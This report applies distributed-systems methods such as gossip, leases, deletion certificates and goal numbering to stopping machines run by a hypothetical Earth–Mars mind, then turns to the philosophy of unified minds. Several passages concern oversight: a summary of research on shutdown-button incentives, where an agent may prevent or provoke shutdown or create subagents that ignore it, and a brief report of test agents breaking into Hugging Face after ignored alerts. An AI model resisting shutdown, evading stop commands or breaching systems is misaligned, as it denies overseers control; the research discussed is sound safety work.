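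With all three defences together, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of only about three runs across 66 tasks. It is unclear why the rate is so much lower for completed runs than for plans. The gap also became 95 per cent shorter, which is the stronger result, but an attacker with a fast program may need very little time.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found the problem in agents that operate web browsers. Web pages often change while an agent is deciding what to do, so the agent may act on an outdated view of the page. The researchers tested ten popular open-source agents and found that such vulnerabilities were widespread. Their defence reduces the risk by watching for changes during planning and checking the page again immediately before the action.

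Research on this is still early. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) lists only these two studies in its category for such gaps.

Combining the check and the action works well when one tool can do both in the same place. If Mars has to act on something that only Earth can check, the information is at least ten minutes old when it arrives. The mind can rely on it only if Earth also guarantees that nothing will change before Mars acts.

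## Delivering new goals and stop commands

When circumstances change, one site may need others to stop what they are doing. Suppose the mind runs a mine on Mars with 1,000 digging machines, each a site. At 12:00 the site on Earth learns that the tunnels are weakening the ground under a nearby station and orders all the machines to stop digging.

A stop command is a write that changes a stored intention from "dig" to "stop". It has to take effect at every site before that site's next action, because a single machine that keeps digging could bring down the station. Eventual consistency sets no time limit for this. Linearizability would guarantee that no machine reads "dig" once the command has finished, but the command couldn't finish until every machine had either confirmed it or lost permission to dig without checking first. By the CAP theorem, if the link to the mine is down, the machines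 must either stand idle or risk carrying on with a goal the mind has given up.

A permanent stop is monotonic in the sense of the CALM theorem because nobody ever withdraws it, so late or repeated copies do no harm. But a machine that keeps digging acts on the conclusion that nobody has ordered a stop, which one more message can overturn. An order to resume withdraws an earlier stop, so the sites also have to agree on which order came later.

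### Direct broadcast and gossip

With direct broadcast, Earth itself sends the command to every site, and the command reaches Mars after 10 minutes. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) describes how this method failed on Xerox's internal network, where several hundred servers kept copies of a directory. Some messages were lost because queues overflowed or a server was unreachable for a long time. The sender also didn't always know about every server. Similarly, Earth's list might lack a machine that joined the mine this morning.

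With *gossip*, every site that knows the news regularly contacts another site at random and passes it on. If each site makes one contact per cycle, the expected number of cycles until all n sites know is about

log₂ n + ln n,

plus a constant. The number of informed sites roughly doubles in each of the early cycles, which accounts for the first term. The second arises because random contacts keep missing the last few sites. The formula gives about 17 cycles for 1,000 sites and 34 for a million. If a cycle takes one second, the whole mine knows about 17 seconds after the first machine does, and Earth doesn't need a complete list.

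The sites should mostly choose nearby partners, because any contact between the planets takes at least 10 minutes. Demers and colleagues had a similar problem with their transatlantic links. In their simulations, favouring nearby partners cut traffic on one link from 75.7 to 2.4 contacts per cycle, while the time to reach the last site rose only from 7.8 to 13.3 cycles.

For a stop command, the last few machines to receive it matter most. Suppose 1 per cent of the machines haven't received it yet. If the informed machines contact others, about 0.37 per cent still haven't received it after another cycle. If the uninformed machines contact others instead, the figure is 0.01 per cent, because a machine misses the command only if it happens to contact another uninformed one.

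Gossip protocols can save traffic by letting a site stop spreading an update after a set number of contacts with sites that already have it. In a simulation with 1,000 sites, 18 per cent never received the update when each site stopped after one such contact. When each stopped after five, about one site in 1,000 never received it, which is still too many for a stop command. Demers and colleagues therefore add a slower process in which pairs of sites compare their entire stores. This process reaches every site with probability 1, but it can't guarantee delivery by any particular time.

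### Goals that return after deletion

After the stop, the mind may want to delete the goal of digging altogether. If each site simply removes the entry, the goal can come back:

1. On 1 July every site deletes the goal except one machine that is off for repairs.
2. On 20 July this machine starts up again and compares its store with a neighbour's.
3. The neighbour has no entry for the goal. It can't distinguish a goal it has deleted from one it has never heard of, so it copies the entry.
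4. Gossip spreads the goal through the mine as if it were new.

Demers and colleagues prevent this with *death certificates*. A site that deletes an item replaces it with a timestamped record of the deletion. This record spreads like any other update and removes every older copy of the item it encounters.

Keeping every deletion certificate forever would take up too much storage. But if sites discard them after 30 days, a machine that was off for 40 days can bring a deleted goal back. Demers and colleagues let most sites discard a certificate after a fixed period, while a few randomly chosen sites keep a dormant copy for much longer. If the old item reaches one of these sites, the site reactivates the certificate and spreads it again. If ten sites keep a copy and half of all sites fail permanently within some period, the chance of losing all ten copies is about one in a thousand. The researchers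 calculated that this would extend their system's record of deletions from 30 days to several years without using more storage.

This works only if certificates normally reach all sites before most sites discard them. Otherwise, sites have to reactivate old certificates more and more often, and the extra traffic slows delivery further until the system breaks down. A mind with few main goals could keep the certificates for those goals forever.

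The mind may also reverse its decision. Suppose engineers secure the ground, and the mind reinstates the goal on 1 September. In October an old copy from June turns up and reactivates the certificate of 1 July. If the certificate got a new timestamp, it would delete the reinstated goal too. Demers and colleagues therefore add a second timestamp that controls only how long the certificate keeps spreading, while the original still determines which copies it deletes.

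Death certificates don't remove what sites have derived from a goal, such as work schedules, summaries or permissions for other machines. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on language-model agents that keep information between tasks. They conclude that nothing in such agents prevents an expired permission from authorising an action, or a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it. They also found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on withdrawing it. Recording which premises each plan depends on, as PlanFence does, would help a mind trace what to cancel.

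### Acting until told to stop, or only with permission

The methods above let a machine dig until it receives a new command. The mind could instead let machines dig only while they have an unexpired permission, called a *lease*. Gray and Cheriton designed this method in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. While a lease is valid, the server may change the file only with the leaseholder's approval. If it can't reach the leaseholder, it waits until the lease runs out.

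We can compare how long each design takes to stop the digging in the worst case. The result depends on four quantities:

- d is the longest message delay while the link works.
- R is the interval at which Earth repeats its stop command or renews its permission.
- L is the length of a lease, counted from when Earth sends it.
- ε is the largest difference between the readings of any two clocks.

If the machines dig until told to stop, they stop after d if the first command arrives. Now suppose the link is down for a time P. The last command sent before it recovers gets lost, and the next one may leave up to R later. The machines therefore stop after at most

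P + R + d.

With leases, the worst case is that Earth has sent a renewal just before it learns of the danger. This lease runs out after L on Earth's clock, and a clock on Mars may be behind by ε. The machines stop after at most

L + ε,

even if no further message gets through.

If the machines are to work without interruption, each renewal must arrive before the previous lease runs out. A lease sent at time s lasts at least until s + L − ε, and the next one arrives by s + R + d. So

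L > R + d + ε.

The worst-case stopping time, L + ε, is therefore longer than R + d + 2ε, which is always longer than d. Leases let the stop happen without a message being delivered, but not faster than the message delay. Allowing interruptions doesn't change this, because a lease shorter than d would expire before it arrived.

Suppose the delay is 10 minutes, Earth renews every minute and the clocks agree to within 0.3 seconds. A lease then has to last just over 11 minutes. With 12-minute leases, all digging stops by 12:12 and 0.3 seconds. To keep the machines working through five lost renewals in a row, a lease has to last just over 16 minutes.

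| | Dig until told to stop | Dig only with a valid lease |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time if the stop command arrives | d | d |
| Stopping time if the link is down for a time P | At most P + R + d | At most L + ε |
| Stopping time if the link never recovers | No limit | At most L + ε |
| Work lost in a long outage | None | Roughly the length of the outage |
| What the limit depends on | A message getting through | Accurate clocks |

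The mind can both send a stop command and let the leases run out. To stop sooner than the delay from Earth allows, it would also have to let someone on Mars order a stop.

Gray and Cheriton point out that only some clock errors are dangerous. If a machine's clock runs slow or Earth's runs fast, a lease may end by Earth's clock while the machine is still digging. The opposite errors only make machines stop too early.

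Short leases need not add much traffic when messages are fast. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of what checking at every access required. Total server traffic was 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expire. They contrast leases with the Andrew file system, which told computers about changes but didn't wait for computers it couldn't reach. A computer that missed the message could use an outdated file until its next check, up to ten minutes later.

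Outages are the larger problem between planets. During a 16-day conjunction, machines with 12-minute leases would be idle almost the whole time. A 17-day lease would keep them working, but a stop command issued at the start might take 17 days to have any effect. The mind can set a different lease length for each activity, with a few minutes for digging near the station and several weeks for the pumps that keep the tunnels dry.

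Web browsers combine both designs. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which an issuer confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the site. Like a lease, the certificate expires on a fixed date. If somebody steals the key before then, the issuer can revoke the certificate, which works like a stop command. Browsers may check for revocation in published lists or with the issuer, but many accept a certificate if they get no reply, because otherwise a fault at one issuer could make thousands of websites unreachable. A stolen key may therefore remain useful until the certificate expires. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, decided to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, already offers certificates that last about six days.

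### Numbering the goals

An order to dig can arrive after the stop command. Earth might send an order at 11:59 that gets lost, then automatically resend it, and the second copy reaches Mars at 12:15. A site that hasn't received notice of the change might also issue new orders under the old goal.

Demers and colleagues' algorithms use last-writer-wins for updates. The mind could similarly make its sites refuse outdated orders:

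1. Each new goal gets the next number. If digging is goal 7, filling the tunnels is goal 8.
2. Each order carries the number of the goal it serves.
3. A site refuses any order whose number is lower than the highest it has seen.
4. A site that receives a higher number obtains the new goal before it carries out the order.

A machine that hasn't received goal 8 will still obey orders under goal 7, so the numbers don't replace delivery or leases. They are most useful if the equipment checks them too, because a drill that has received an order under goal 8 will then reject digging orders from any site still on goal 7. The sites must also agree on who may issue numbers, or Earth and the Moon might each announce a different goal 8.

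Stop commands require more caution. A machine that receives one with an old number can pause and ask, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an ignored stop command.

### Eight servers at Knight Capital

In 2012, a failure occurred at the trading firm Knight Capital because one site missed an update and orders didn't indicate which version they belonged to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

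Knight sent its share orders to the market through eight servers, which still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Knight's code for a new trading programme reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. The firm installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked.

On 1 August, the flag started the new programme on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg divided each customer's order into smaller ones and could originally stop once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, and it hadn't tested Power Peg afterwards. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the servers. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars.

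Knight had no procedure for halting the servers when they behaved abnormally. While looking for the fault, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. All eight servers now ran the same version, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven began to use Power Peg as well. Making the copies consistent increased the damage because they all now had the wrong version. A version number on each order would have let an outdated server reject it.

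The stopping times derived earlier start when somebody gives the command, but people may take much longer to realise that they should give it. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff decided the test didn't need to stop, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

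### Finding out whether everything has stopped

A machine may be mid-action when the stop command arrives, and it might have to support the tunnel roof before it can safely stop. If the longest such action takes time a, both worst-case stopping times increase by a. With leases, the mind can avoid this increase by letting a machine start an action only if it can finish before its lease runs out. L must then be greater than R + d + ε + a for work to continue uninterrupted.

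Earth also can't be sure that all work has ended, even if every machine has reported that it is idle. Suppose a rock crusher reports at 12:30 that it is idle. At 12:31 a digging machine sends it one last load and finishes its own work. At 12:32 the digging machine reports that it is idle, but the crusher is running again.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this problem for work that starts at one site and spreads as sites delegate tasks to each other:

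1. The recipient of every message that delegates work must eventually send back one acknowledgement.
2. When an idle site receives such a message, it remembers the sender and saves that acknowledgement for last.
3. It sends this last acknowledgement only after it has finished its own work and received acknowledgements for everything it delegated.
4. When the site that started the work has received all its acknowledgements, all the work has ended.

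The method works because no site acknowledges the site that activated it while it is still active. The activating site must wait for this acknowledgement before it can send its own, and so on back to the site that started the work. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting site receives its last acknowledgement only after all the work has ended, and within a bounded number of steps of that point.

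Suppose Earth started the digging and the last machine secures its tunnel at 12:15. The final acknowledgement reaches Earth at 12:25, so Earth learns 10 minutes after the fact that everything has stopped.

The method requires sites to track acknowledgements from the start of the work, although later algorithms can begin while work is under way. It also assumes that messages arrive and sites don't break down. If a machine fails before sending its acknowledgement, Earth waits forever and can't tell whether the machine is still digging. With 12-minute leases, Earth could conclude shortly after 12:12 that even a silent machine had stopped, provided the machine's clock worked, it obeyed the lease, and it never started an action it couldn't finish in time. If machines delegate work, the leases they pass on must not outlast their own.

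### When old and new goals overlap

Suppose the new goal is to fill the tunnels. Earth and the Moon adopt it at 12:00, but Mars keeps digging until 12:10. As the news then spreads through the mine, some machines fill tunnels that others are still extending. If the link fails, the two goals may coexist as long as the outage lasts.

Leases can prevent this overlap. At 12:00 Earth stops renewing the leases for digging and sends new ones for filling, which become valid at 12:13. By then all the old leases have run out, so no machine digs while another fills. A machine that misses the message stands idle. Without leases, Earth would have to wait at least 20 minutes for confirmation from all 1,000 machines, and a single broken machine could delay the change indefinitely. If the mind can't wait, then during the transition it could restrict its sites to actions that serve both goals, such as supporting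 tunnel roofs.

If a machine that hasn't received the new goal starts up another machine, the new one may inherit the old goal of digging without being on anyone's list. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five conditions for an AI agent with a shutdown button. One is that the agent should have an incentive to create subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. Nayebi (2026) still uses the five conditions to define *corrigibility*, which means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. In the mine, a machine could meet part of the condition on subagents and successors by giving each new machine the current goal number, a lease no longer than its own and a place in the network that delivers stop commands.

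But numbers and leases only help if the sites obey them. Soares and colleagues study this problem for agents that maximise expected utility. In their simplest design, the agent pursues its normal goal unless somebody presses a shutdown button, after which it gets a fixed reward for shutting down. They prove that if the reward is too low, the agent can have an incentive to prevent people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, an incentive to make them press it. In their example, making both outcomes equally valuable removes both incentives. However, an indifferent agent has no particular reason to ensure that commands reach it, or to avoid creating subagents that would ignore them. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions, and they add that defining a safe shutdown is itself difficult.

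## Where the storage analogy fails

So far, this report has treated the ship's mind as a set of stores in which beliefs are values and recall is a read. Minds differ from stores in several ways that limit what we can learn about them from consistency models. Engineers can repair some of the mismatches with their existing tools, but they can't use those tools to determine how many minds a system contains.

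### Who reads a mind's beliefs

A database has clients, the people or programs that send it requests. Whether the database satisfies a consistency model depends on the answers its clients get. But a mind has no separate client. When Mars recalls that nobody has the ship, the store and the reader are parts of the same mind.

The best reply is that a mind contains its own clients. Contents have access unity only if the same systems, such as those for speech and reasoning, can use them. We can treat each of these systems as a client and ask what its reads return.

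However, the ship's mind has one speech system on Earth and another on Mars, so no content is ever available to literally the same system in both places. Doing the same job isn't enough to make the two count as the same, because the speech systems of two strangers also do the same job. We therefore have to assume that the parts on Earth and Mars belong to one mind before we can ask whether they have access unity.

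Recalling a memory may also change it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, say that human self-knowledge probably involves a lot of reconstruction and inference. If recalling a promise rewrites the memory of it, recall is a read and a write in one operation. Consistency models can include such operations, but the proof of which guarantee is the strongest possible without waiting assumes that reads change nothing.

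### What beliefs mean

A store treats "bridge: out" only as a string of characters, but a thinker also treats it as a reason to expect late deliveries and to doubt a report that a rover has just crossed the bridge.

Engineers have long designed stores that take some account of meaning. In *Lazy Replication*, Ladin, Liskov and colleagues consider it inefficient to make every site apply all operations in the same order, and they use the meaning of the operations to relax that order. *A Constraint-based Formalism for Consistency in Replicated Systems* uses constraints to describe stores such as Bayou.

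But such stores enforce only the rules they are given, and beliefs have connections that nobody has listed. Suppose a test on Earth shows that the steel in the bridge was brittle. The result casts doubt on every other structure made from the same steel, but the mind may discover that connection only by thinking about it. Causal consistency would deliver the test result to Mars before the conclusions Earth drew from it, but it can't guarantee that Mars draws any conclusions of its own.

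### Degrees of consistency

A history either satisfies a consistency model or violates it. It violates linearizability whether one read in a billion is stale or all of them are. The unity of a mind seems to come in degrees, so a measure of it should allow for degrees.

Yu and Vahdat, in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Consistency Model for Replicated Services*, fill the gap between strong consistency and no guarantee at all. An application first chooses its units of consistency, which they call *conits*. For an airline, a conit might be the seats on one flight. The application can then limit three quantities for each conit:

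- *Numerical error* is the total weight of the changes that a site hasn't received.
- *Order error* is the number of changes at a site whose final place in the common order is still uncertain.
- *Staleness* is the time since another site accepted the oldest missing change.

The table below applies the numbers from one of their examples to a depot's supplies, with each change weighted by the number of crates.

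| | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on record | 2 water, 1 food, 1 water, 3 food | 2 water, 1 food |
| Changes missing | 1 food, recorded on Mars | 1 food, 1 water, 3 food, all recorded on Earth |
| Numerical error | 1 | 5 |
| Order error | 3 | 2 |

If all three limits are zero, the store is strongly consistent. With looser limits, a site can act at once until the next operation would exceed one of them. It must then exchange messages. In Yu and Vahdat's tests, this let applications handle up to ten times as many requests as strong consistency did. Each site can have its own limits. If Mars may miss at most 5 crates, Earth can record changes worth 5 crates and must then wait up to 20 minutes for confirmation.

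The weights are hard to set for a mind. Designers can say how much a crate matters, but "the ship is free" looked like a minor entry until two sites relied on it. The measure also compares each site with a "final image", the state after every change has arrived everywhere. Yu and Vahdat describe this image as unknown. A mind that never stops thinking may never reach such a state, and different merge rules would lead to different ones. The three numbers also don't form a single scale. In the example, Earth has the smaller numerical error but the larger order error.

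Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, measure consistency by probability instead. Suppose a store has N copies, each write goes to W of them, and each read consults R, all chosen at random. The probability that a read misses all of the last k versions is

[C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)]ᵏ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three copies and one copy for each read and write, a read returns the latest version only a third of the time. But it returns one of the last two versions 56 per cent of the time, one of the last five 87 per cent of the time, and one of the last ten 98 per cent of the time. If each write goes to two copies, a read returns one of the last five versions more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

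Bailis and colleagues also calculate how soon after a write a read is likely to return the new value. In one company's system, the probability reached 99.9 per cent after 45.5 milliseconds with spinning disks and 1.85 milliseconds with solid-state drives.

If news from Earth takes ten minutes to reach Mars, the probability that Mars has it is zero until then. If each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost and Earth repeats the news every minute, the probability is 90 per cent after 10 minutes, 99 per cent after 11 and 99.9 per cent after 12. Access unity therefore has a degree for each content and each pair of sites. This degree doesn't measure how far the sites are one mind, because two business partners with a shared calendar can also reach 99.9 per cent.

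### Acting in step without messages

Suppose sites on Earth and Mars run the same deterministic program with the same memories. A star explodes, both sites see it, and both point a telescope at it. They have acted together without exchanging a message. A consistency model represents their actions as two concurrent writes with the same value, which is also how it would represent a coincidence.

We can partly repair the analogy by treating the program as a stored item that was written before the sites separated and that both sites read. The history then contains the common cause of their agreement. But it doesn't contain what the program does with a given input, so we can't use it to predict when the sites will agree.

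The sites also need the same inputs to stay in step, and on the day of the double promise they got different ones. Ada asked for the ship on Earth and Ben asked for it on Mars. The promises conflicted because both sites followed the same rule, "promise the ship to the first person who asks, if it is free". If all customers had entered their names on a public list a week earlier, and both sites had applied the same rule to that list, they would have promised the ship to the same person.

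Could such sites share one consciousness? *Reasons, Persons, and Physics* (2021) describes a machine that turns a person into two indistinguishable individuals, and discusses whether the two would have the same self-consciousness. According to the paper, denying this seems to imply either that consciousness is more than a physical process or that matter has some "proto-consciousness". This leaves out the simpler possibility that two identical physical processes could produce two experiences, just as two identical clocks are separate objects.

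*Refuting Strong AI* (2019) quotes the philosopher Arnold Zuboff as saying in 1990 that an experience would be numerically the same wherever it occurred. If he is right, two sites in exactly the same state have one experience, even if no signal ever passes between them. No consistency model could describe this kind of unity, because it doesn't depend on communication.

### Disunity in one place

A mind can be divided even when its parts are close together. As a last resort against severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. When researchers show these patients the word "TAXABLE" so that each hemisphere sees only part of it, the patients typically say they see "ABLE" but write "TAX" with the left hand. The hemispheres are side by side, so delay can't explain the difference.

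A storage model can describe a split brain as a permanent partition between two stores, but this description is incomplete because deeper connections between the hemispheres remain, and an emotion may affect both. In everyday life, patients show few signs of division. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that both hemispheres can get the same information, for example when the patient moves, and so may act in step.

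The hemispheres can also influence each other through the outside world, since one can see what the other makes the hand do. Some philosophers think this feedback through action and perception helps unify a mind. Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that many animals have few direct connections between their hemispheres but still act as single agents. Critics, including Elizabeth Schechter, reply that signals leaving the mind and returning through the senses don't count as integration within it.

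Distance is therefore only one possible cause of disunity. Lewis's brain was intact when he held his conflicting beliefs about Princeton. If engineers moved the Mars site next to the Earth site, the delay would almost disappear, but the mind might still fail to compare its beliefs.

### One mind or 201

Two companies can share a linearizable ledger without becoming one mind, so we can't determine how many minds there are from a consistency level alone. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that there is sometimes no definite number.

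Schwitzgebel and Nelson take their example, the *ancillary mind*, from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. In the example, a computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. They assume that computers can be conscious and that what matters for consciousness is how a system processes information.

| Arrangement | Number of minds |
|---|---|
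| Aleph does all the thinking, and the robots only send it camera and microphone signals | 1 |
| The robots do all the thinking, and Aleph only passes on messages | 200 |
| All of them think, but exchange thin signals that each receiver has to interpret | 201 |
| All of them think, and the signals are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where a step takes place | 1 |
| The connections are somewhere between the last two cases | Indeterminate |

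In the indeterminate case, sixteen robots might judge that a field of flowers is 50 per cent blue, while four judge that it is 70 per cent blue. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure or the average of 54 per cent, and the robots could then correct their own figures or compromise. If a robot's plan to pick one flower has strength 3.4 and Aleph's instruction to pick another has strength 2.6, the robot follows its own plan. If the strengths are reversed, it follows Aleph's instruction.

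Suppose Aleph now asks a robot what it sees. This is introspection if they are parts of one mind, and communication if they are two minds. A history of reads and writes records the same read in both cases. Schwitzgebel and Nelson conclude that the exchange may be neither definitely introspection nor definitely communication. They also ask who is making a promise when a robot utters one. Ben would want to know this about his promise from Mars.

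In their main argument, they imagine connecting separate minds bit by bit until they form a single one. It would be surprising if one extra bit turned 201 minds into one. We could build a similar series with consistency models by moving one belief at a time from eventual consistency to linearizability. Each step makes a precise change to one belief's guarantee, but no step obviously changes the number of minds.

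Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider three objections. The first is that we should count bodies, which gives 201 in their example. They set this view aside because they are interested in persons as thinkers. They add that gaps in space don't matter if signals cross them without meaningful delay, so the example doesn't settle what happens when a signal takes ten minutes.

Another objection is that a system might change abruptly once its parts are sufficiently connected, as water does when it freezes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that some systems might, but they see no reason why every possible design should, or why the change should come exactly at the point where many minds become one.

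The remaining objection, *Discrete Phenomenal Realism*, holds that the number of subjects is always definite, because either there is something it is like to be a given robot or there isn't. The reply is that, if so, two systems could differ by one tiny connection and behave almost identically, yet one would have 201 streams of experience and the other only one.

They also describe two robots that share most of their circuits, which sit in a box hovering between them. The box produces three experiences, and each robot has one more of its own. If the robots share those three experiences, an experience can be unified with two others that aren't unified with each other. If each robot has its own copies, one process in the box produces each of the three twice, although it would produce each only once if a single robot were attached.

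The case gets harder if 200 robots share 999,999 experiences and each also sees one faint shape of its own. Suppose a switch turns off the shapes. If the robots become one mind, a barely noticeable change has removed 199 minds. If they remain 200 minds, they all have the same experiences from the same circuits, and it is unclear what makes them different minds.

These arguments show that a definite count has strange consequences, but not that it is impossible. Someone who thinks subjects are basic facts about the world could accept a sharp boundary that nobody can detect.

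### Partial unity and concurrency

In *partial unity*, A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C. The robots that share a box may be an example. Some philosophers describe split-brain patients this way. On their account, the experiences of "TAX" and "ABLE" are not unified with each other, but a single feeling of fear is unified with both. Partial unity can vary in degree, which might explain why patients seem more divided in experiments than at home.

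One objection to partially unified consciousness is that nobody can imagine what it is like. Schechter answers that nobody can imagine having two separate streams from a single point of view either, and that we shouldn't rule out both descriptions without looking at the evidence. She rejects partial unity for another reason. If the two halves of the brain belong to different subjects, a shared experience such as fear would belong to both subjects, but an experience's identity depends partly on whose it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that two subjects might share part of their physical basis, and that this part might be enough to produce a shared experience.

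Concurrency has the same pattern. The promise to Ben is concurrent with both the promise to Ada and the Moon's receipt of that news, but those two are not concurrent with each other. A relation with this pattern can therefore be coherent, so the pattern alone is no reason to reject partial unity.

The comparison between concurrency and unity is limited because concurrency is an absence of influence, while unity is a connection. Relations based on an absence often fail to be transitive. For example, Ada is not related to Ben, and Ben is not related to Ada's sister, but Ada is related to her sister.

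A relay station halfway between Earth and Mars is a closer parallel. Two sites count as connected if one can get an answer from the other within 10 minutes. The relay is connected to both planets, but the planets are not connected to each other, because a signal's round trip between them takes 20 minutes. Access can therefore be partially unified. This doesn't show that experience can be, since each planet might have its own copy of an experience based on the relay's reports.

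### Bennett's limit on the size of a conscious moment

Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, derives a maximum size for a mind from a requirement on connections. The paper is a preprint from March 2026 and hasn't gone through peer review. It starts from the common idea that a conscious moment occupies a short window of time, θ, and compares two ways in which the moment's ingredients, such as a sight and a sound, could fit into it:

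- Under *Arpeggio*, each ingredient occurs at some time during the window.
- Under *Chord*, all the ingredients are present together at one instant during the window, and the sites that carry them exchange influence within it.

Suppose a 50-millisecond window contains a flash of red in the first 20 milliseconds and a sound in the last 20. The window meets the condition for Arpeggio but not for Chord.

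Let D be the largest distance between any two sites and v the highest speed of a signal. If Chord is correct, D has a limit:

1. Draw a link between any two sites that must influence each other directly. A signal has to be able to travel along each link and back within θ.
2. At least one of the two directions takes no longer than θ/2, so linked sites are at most vθ/2 apart.
3. Let h be the number of links on the shortest route between the two sites that need the most links. No two sites can then be more than h × vθ/2 apart.

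With κ = h/2, this gives

D ≤ κvθ.

If all sites communicate through a hub, h is 2 and κ is 1. If every site links directly to every other, h is 1 and κ is 1/2. In Bennett's example, the window is 20 milliseconds and signals travel at 10 metres a second, so the largest possible diameter is 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 centimetres with direct links.

Light travels 15,000 kilometres in 50 milliseconds, so with a hub and a window of that length, a conscious moment could span the Earth but couldn't include the Moon. Earth and Mars would need a window of at least 10 minutes with a hub halfway between them, or 20 minutes with a direct link.

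The limit doesn't guarantee that all parts of a moment can influence each other. In a chain of 101 sites, h is 100 and κ is 50, so the moment could be 50 times as wide as the distance a signal covers in the window. A signal from one end would not reach the other until long after the window had closed.

Bennett stresses that the limit applies only if Chord is correct. He supports Chord with experiments in which conscious perception goes with synchronised activity in distant parts of the brain. During deep sleep, by contrast, a stimulated area responds strongly but the response doesn't spread. He accepts that this doesn't prove Chord. In his simulation, unified moments become rare near the predicted sizes. But the simulation counts a moment as unified only if the required exchanges finish in time, so it tests the geometry and not the claim about consciousness.

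Bennett requires an exchange of influence because two distant neurons could happen to be in the right states at the same time, and he doubts that this would make them parts of one moment. Sites that run the same program would also fail his test if they couldn't exchange signals in time, even though it is no coincidence that their states match.

A machine in one place can also fail to meet Chord's condition. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, a 2026 symposium paper, Bennett proves that if at most c ingredients can be active at once, a moment that needs more than c of them never occurs as a whole, however fast the machine switches between them. Under Chord, a computer that takes one step at a time couldn't have an experience that needs two ingredients at once.

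### One instant on two planets

Chord needs an "objective instant" that all the sites share. In Bennett's symposium paper, objective time is a series of numbered steps, and events are simultaneous if they have the same number. Relativity provides no such numbering for distant events. Suppose an ingredient on Earth and another on Mars both last from 12:00 to 12:01. Someone flying between the planets at more than a tenth of the speed of light would find that one ingredient had ended before the other began.

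Bennett could choose the frame of reference in which the planets are almost at rest, but it is hard to see why an experience should depend on that choice. He could instead require the ingredients to overlap for every observer. Each ingredient must then last long enough for light from the start of the other to reach it. If light takes 10 minutes to travel between them, two ingredients that both begin at noon must last until at least 12:10. Cooper and Marzullo's "definitely" test is similar, but it uses actual messages instead of possible light signals.

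The repair makes no difference for a brain, because light crosses 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond, while Bennett estimates that cortical states last between 10 and 100 milliseconds. Relativity matters only for minds so large or so fast that their states change before light can cross them.

Pruss (2017), in *Special Relativity and physicalism*, considers a more general argument. Whether someone feels cold while seeing a red cube doesn't seem to depend on an observer's motion, but whether events in different parts of the brain are simultaneous does. This would mean that perceptions are not physical events. Nautilus' *Consciousness Is In Your Head. I Consulted Einstein* (2023) instead argues from relativity that anything that shares a time with a physical event in all frames of reference also shares its location. An experience that shared a time with events on two planets would then have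 to be on both.

Pruss is not a physicalist, but he doesn't find the argument against physicalism very strong. *Functionalists*, who identify mental states by their causes and effects, can say mental time differs from physical time. He imagines a universe with four dimensions of space in which a copy of Napoleon's whole life exists at one instant, extended along the fourth dimension. If the causal pattern is the same, a functionalist should say the copy has Napoleon's mental life, including its sequence of experiences, although no physical time passes. Anyone who thinks causes must come before their effects will reject this, but the milder claim that events at different physical times can belong to one mental moment doesn't depend on the example.

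### Slow unity

On a functionalist view, a slow mind could be as unified as a fast one. A signal at 10 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 15 milliseconds, and a signal from Earth to Mars takes 40,000 times as long. If everything else in the planetary mind were also 40,000 times slower, its processes would have the same causal pattern as those in the brain. A window of 50 milliseconds would become 33 minutes, and a thought that takes a human one second would take 11 hours. Bennett's formula is consistent with this, because it depends only on how D compares with vθ.

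Bennett replies that nobody can lengthen the window at will, since the ingredients may not last that long. A pattern of nerve signals that disappears after 50 milliseconds is gone long before a 33-minute window ends, but longer-lasting ingredients might remain. He calculates that an ant colony 10 metres across could stay within the size limit if its ingredients were things like scent trails, which last for hours, though he doubts that such ingredients would meet his other conditions. A mind made of stored beliefs can easily keep them unchanged for half an hour.

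Even if the slow mind were unified, it would be too slow for its tasks. A rover would reach the broken bridge long before Earth and Mars had finished a joint thought about it. The two sites might therefore keep thinking quickly on their own while also sharing slower joint thoughts. Fast moments on each planet and slow moments across both could then all meet Bennett's conditions. Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow for a similar overlap in the ancillary system, which they say might contain 202 minds (Aleph, the 200 robots and the whole), while Earth and Mars would have three, one on each planet and one across both.
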